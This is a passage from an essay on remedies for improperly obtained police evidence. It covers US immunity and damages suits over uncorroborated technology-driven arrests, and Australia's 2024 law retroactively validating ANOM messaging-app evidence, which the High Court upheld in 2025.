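Judge Meredith refused Kilmer immunity at this stage and let the claims of false arrest and malicious prosecution proceed. ID Tech reports that the judge saw "good reason" to believe no warrant would have followed if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion. The court in *Tolbert* must answer much the same question about what a judge would have done with the missing facts, though Tolbert's lawyers want a gun excluded from evidence, while Osorio's want compensation.

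Qualified immunity and the good-faith exception also share a standard, since in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) the Supreme Court judged an officer sued over a warrant by the objective reasonableness test it had used in *Leon*. Both rules therefore favour officers who use a new tool before any court has condemned the practice, so the Kentucky ruling matters beyond Osorio's own claim. A detective elsewhere who arrests somebody on an uncorroborated match will now find it a little harder to say that nobody could have known it was illegal. However, one trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts and usually isn't enough to make law clearly established.

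Damages claims can address errors that exclusion misses, because they do not depend on a criminal trial. When police arrest the wrong person, there is often no evidence to exclude, and prosecutors drop the case once the alibi is confirmed. The person arrested can still sue. Lipps is seeking $10 million from Fargo and one of its detectives, and she also wants to hold the city liable for its training and supervision.

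Killinger's suit extends the idea to a search run by a casino rather than the police. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project took up his case in September 2026. The casino's software did not need a public authority's approval, and a defendant could hardly object that it lacked a warrant. But the officer still needed probable cause for the arrest, and a court can ask whether an unconfirmed alert from a private company was enough.

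Damages are also an incomplete remedy. A jury would be unlikely to award much to a man in whose apartment police found the murder weapon, even if the detective had lied to get in. Abolishing exclusion would therefore leave someone in Tolbert's position with little, as abolishing damages would Osorio. Suits are slow too. Osorio was arrested in 2024, and the ruling that his case may proceed came two years later. American cities usually pay the damages awarded against their officers, so a suit may affect the detective only indirectly, through a supervisor or the city's insurers.

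Larger awards could even make hiding more tempting, because they penalise only officers who are found out. In the invented example, if 1% of hidden searches come to light, discovery must cost 300 units for hiding to be as expensive as taking care. If only 0.1% come to light, it must cost 3,000. Damages therefore deter concealment properly only where police must also record their searches and prosecutors must disclose them.

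### Australia's repair of the ANOM evidence

Lawmakers can also remove the uncertainty after the event by declaring the evidence lawful. Australia did this for ANOM, the encrypted messaging app that the FBI secretly ran. ANOM did not depend on AI, but a parliament could do the same for evidence from any tool whose authorisation was in doubt.

*AN0M in the High Court* (Balani, 2026) reports that 921 phones with the AN0M app circulated in Australia between October 2018 and June 2021. Whenever a user pressed "send", the app made a second copy of the message, with additional data about it, and sent the copy to a server that the Australian Federal Police could access. The police collected about 28 million messages this way. *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Bill 2024*, Gibson's briefing for members of parliament, reports that prosecutors had charged 392 people with 2,355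 offences by June 2024.

The police had eleven warrants to use surveillance devices, access computers and search premises, but none under the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979, which makes unlawfully intercepted messages inadmissible. Two defendants, CD and TB, accused of firearms offences and of taking part in a criminal organisation, argued that copying a message as the user sent it was interception. English judges had faced nearly the same question over EncroChat, but in that case interception would have made the messages inadmissible even if police had held an interception warrant. The Australian defendants' objection was only that police lacked one.

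The trial judge in South Australia held that the police had not intercepted anything, and the state's Court of Appeal agreed. On 7 November 2024 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, agreed to hear a further appeal. Two weeks later the Attorney-General introduced a bill to settle the point. Both houses passed it by 28 November, and it was in force on 11 December.

The Parliament of Australia's *Surveillance Legislation (Confirmation of Application) Act 2024* lists the eleven warrants by date and reference number. Information that police obtained under them, or purportedly under them, "is taken for all purposes" never to have been intercepted. Anything that would otherwise have been unlawful is treated as always having been lawful, even if this affects people's existing rights. Courts must also treat the evidence as properly obtained, so judges cannot use their general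 discretion to exclude it as illegally gathered. Gibson notes that this protection extends to derived evidence. The Act also covers cases that had already begun, and provides for compensation only if it deprives somebody of property.

CD and TB then challenged the Act, arguing that Parliament had taken over the work of the courts by deciding a disputed point in a pending case. The High Court unanimously upheld the Act on 8 October 2025.

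In the main judgment in *CD v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025), the High Court of Australia's judges accepted that only courts may decide whether somebody is guilty, but said that Parliament may regulate evidence and attach new legal consequences to past events. They relied on *Nicholas v The Queen*, a 1998 decision upholding a law that required courts to disregard certain offences by police when deciding whether to admit evidence. They distinguished *Liyanage v The Queen*, in which the Privy Council in London struck down legislation designed to secure the conviction and harsher punishment of particular prisoners, because the ANOM Act still requires the prosecution to prove every element of the offences. Since the Act was valid, the appeal no longer had a purpose, and the High Court ended it without deciding whether the police had intercepted the messages.

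Balani objects that the judges looked more at the form of the law than at its practical effect. The messages are most of the evidence in many of these prosecutions, so a rule that secures their admission comes close to securing a conviction. Defendants can still dispute who wrote a message and what it meant, but the EncroChat defendants in Germany have the same limited freedom, and it hasn't often led to acquittals that survive on appeal.

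### Whether repair laws reward carelessness

It is hard to call the Australian police careless, because they went to the courts for eleven warrants and every court that ruled on the interception question agreed with their reading of the law. Information Age's *Was data lawfully obtained from encrypted app AN0M* reports that the Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, told Parliament that the bill was consistent with those rulings and applied only to specified warrants from one operation. Hundreds of prosecutions depended on a technical point that nobody could have settled in 2018. Excluding the messages would have punished the police for a reasonable guess, much as excluding the evidence in *Chatrie* would have.

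Police have less reason to take care over authorisation if they expect judges or lawmakers to save defective evidence next time. In the invented example, taking care is no longer worthwhile once judges and lawmakers together save more than half of the defective cases, whichever of them does it. One repair law doesn't establish that expectation, and no detective investigating a burglary will count on Parliament. But officers planning an operation against thousands of users might, because a government is most likely to legislate when hundreds of prosecutions are at stake. Evidence from a wide capture is therefore more likely to be saved, even though a wide capture does the most harm if the authorisation was wrong and its planners have the most time and legal help to get it right.

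Parliament added to the problem by acting after the High Court had agreed to hear the appeal but before it could rule, so the defendants lost their argument without the court deciding it. If the High Court had ruled first and found that there had been interception, Parliament could still have considered legislating to save the cases, and police would at least have known which warrant they had needed.

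Dreyfus said the law was narrow, and the government said it left police powers unchanged, but this also means the Act settles only the status of the old messages. Police who want to run a similar app today have a favourable ruling from South Australia's Court of Appeal. They have no decision from the High Court and no guidance from Parliament on whether to apply for an interception warrant. Parliament could have preserved the ANOM evidence and also required such a warrant in future, which would have given police a clear reason to take more care.
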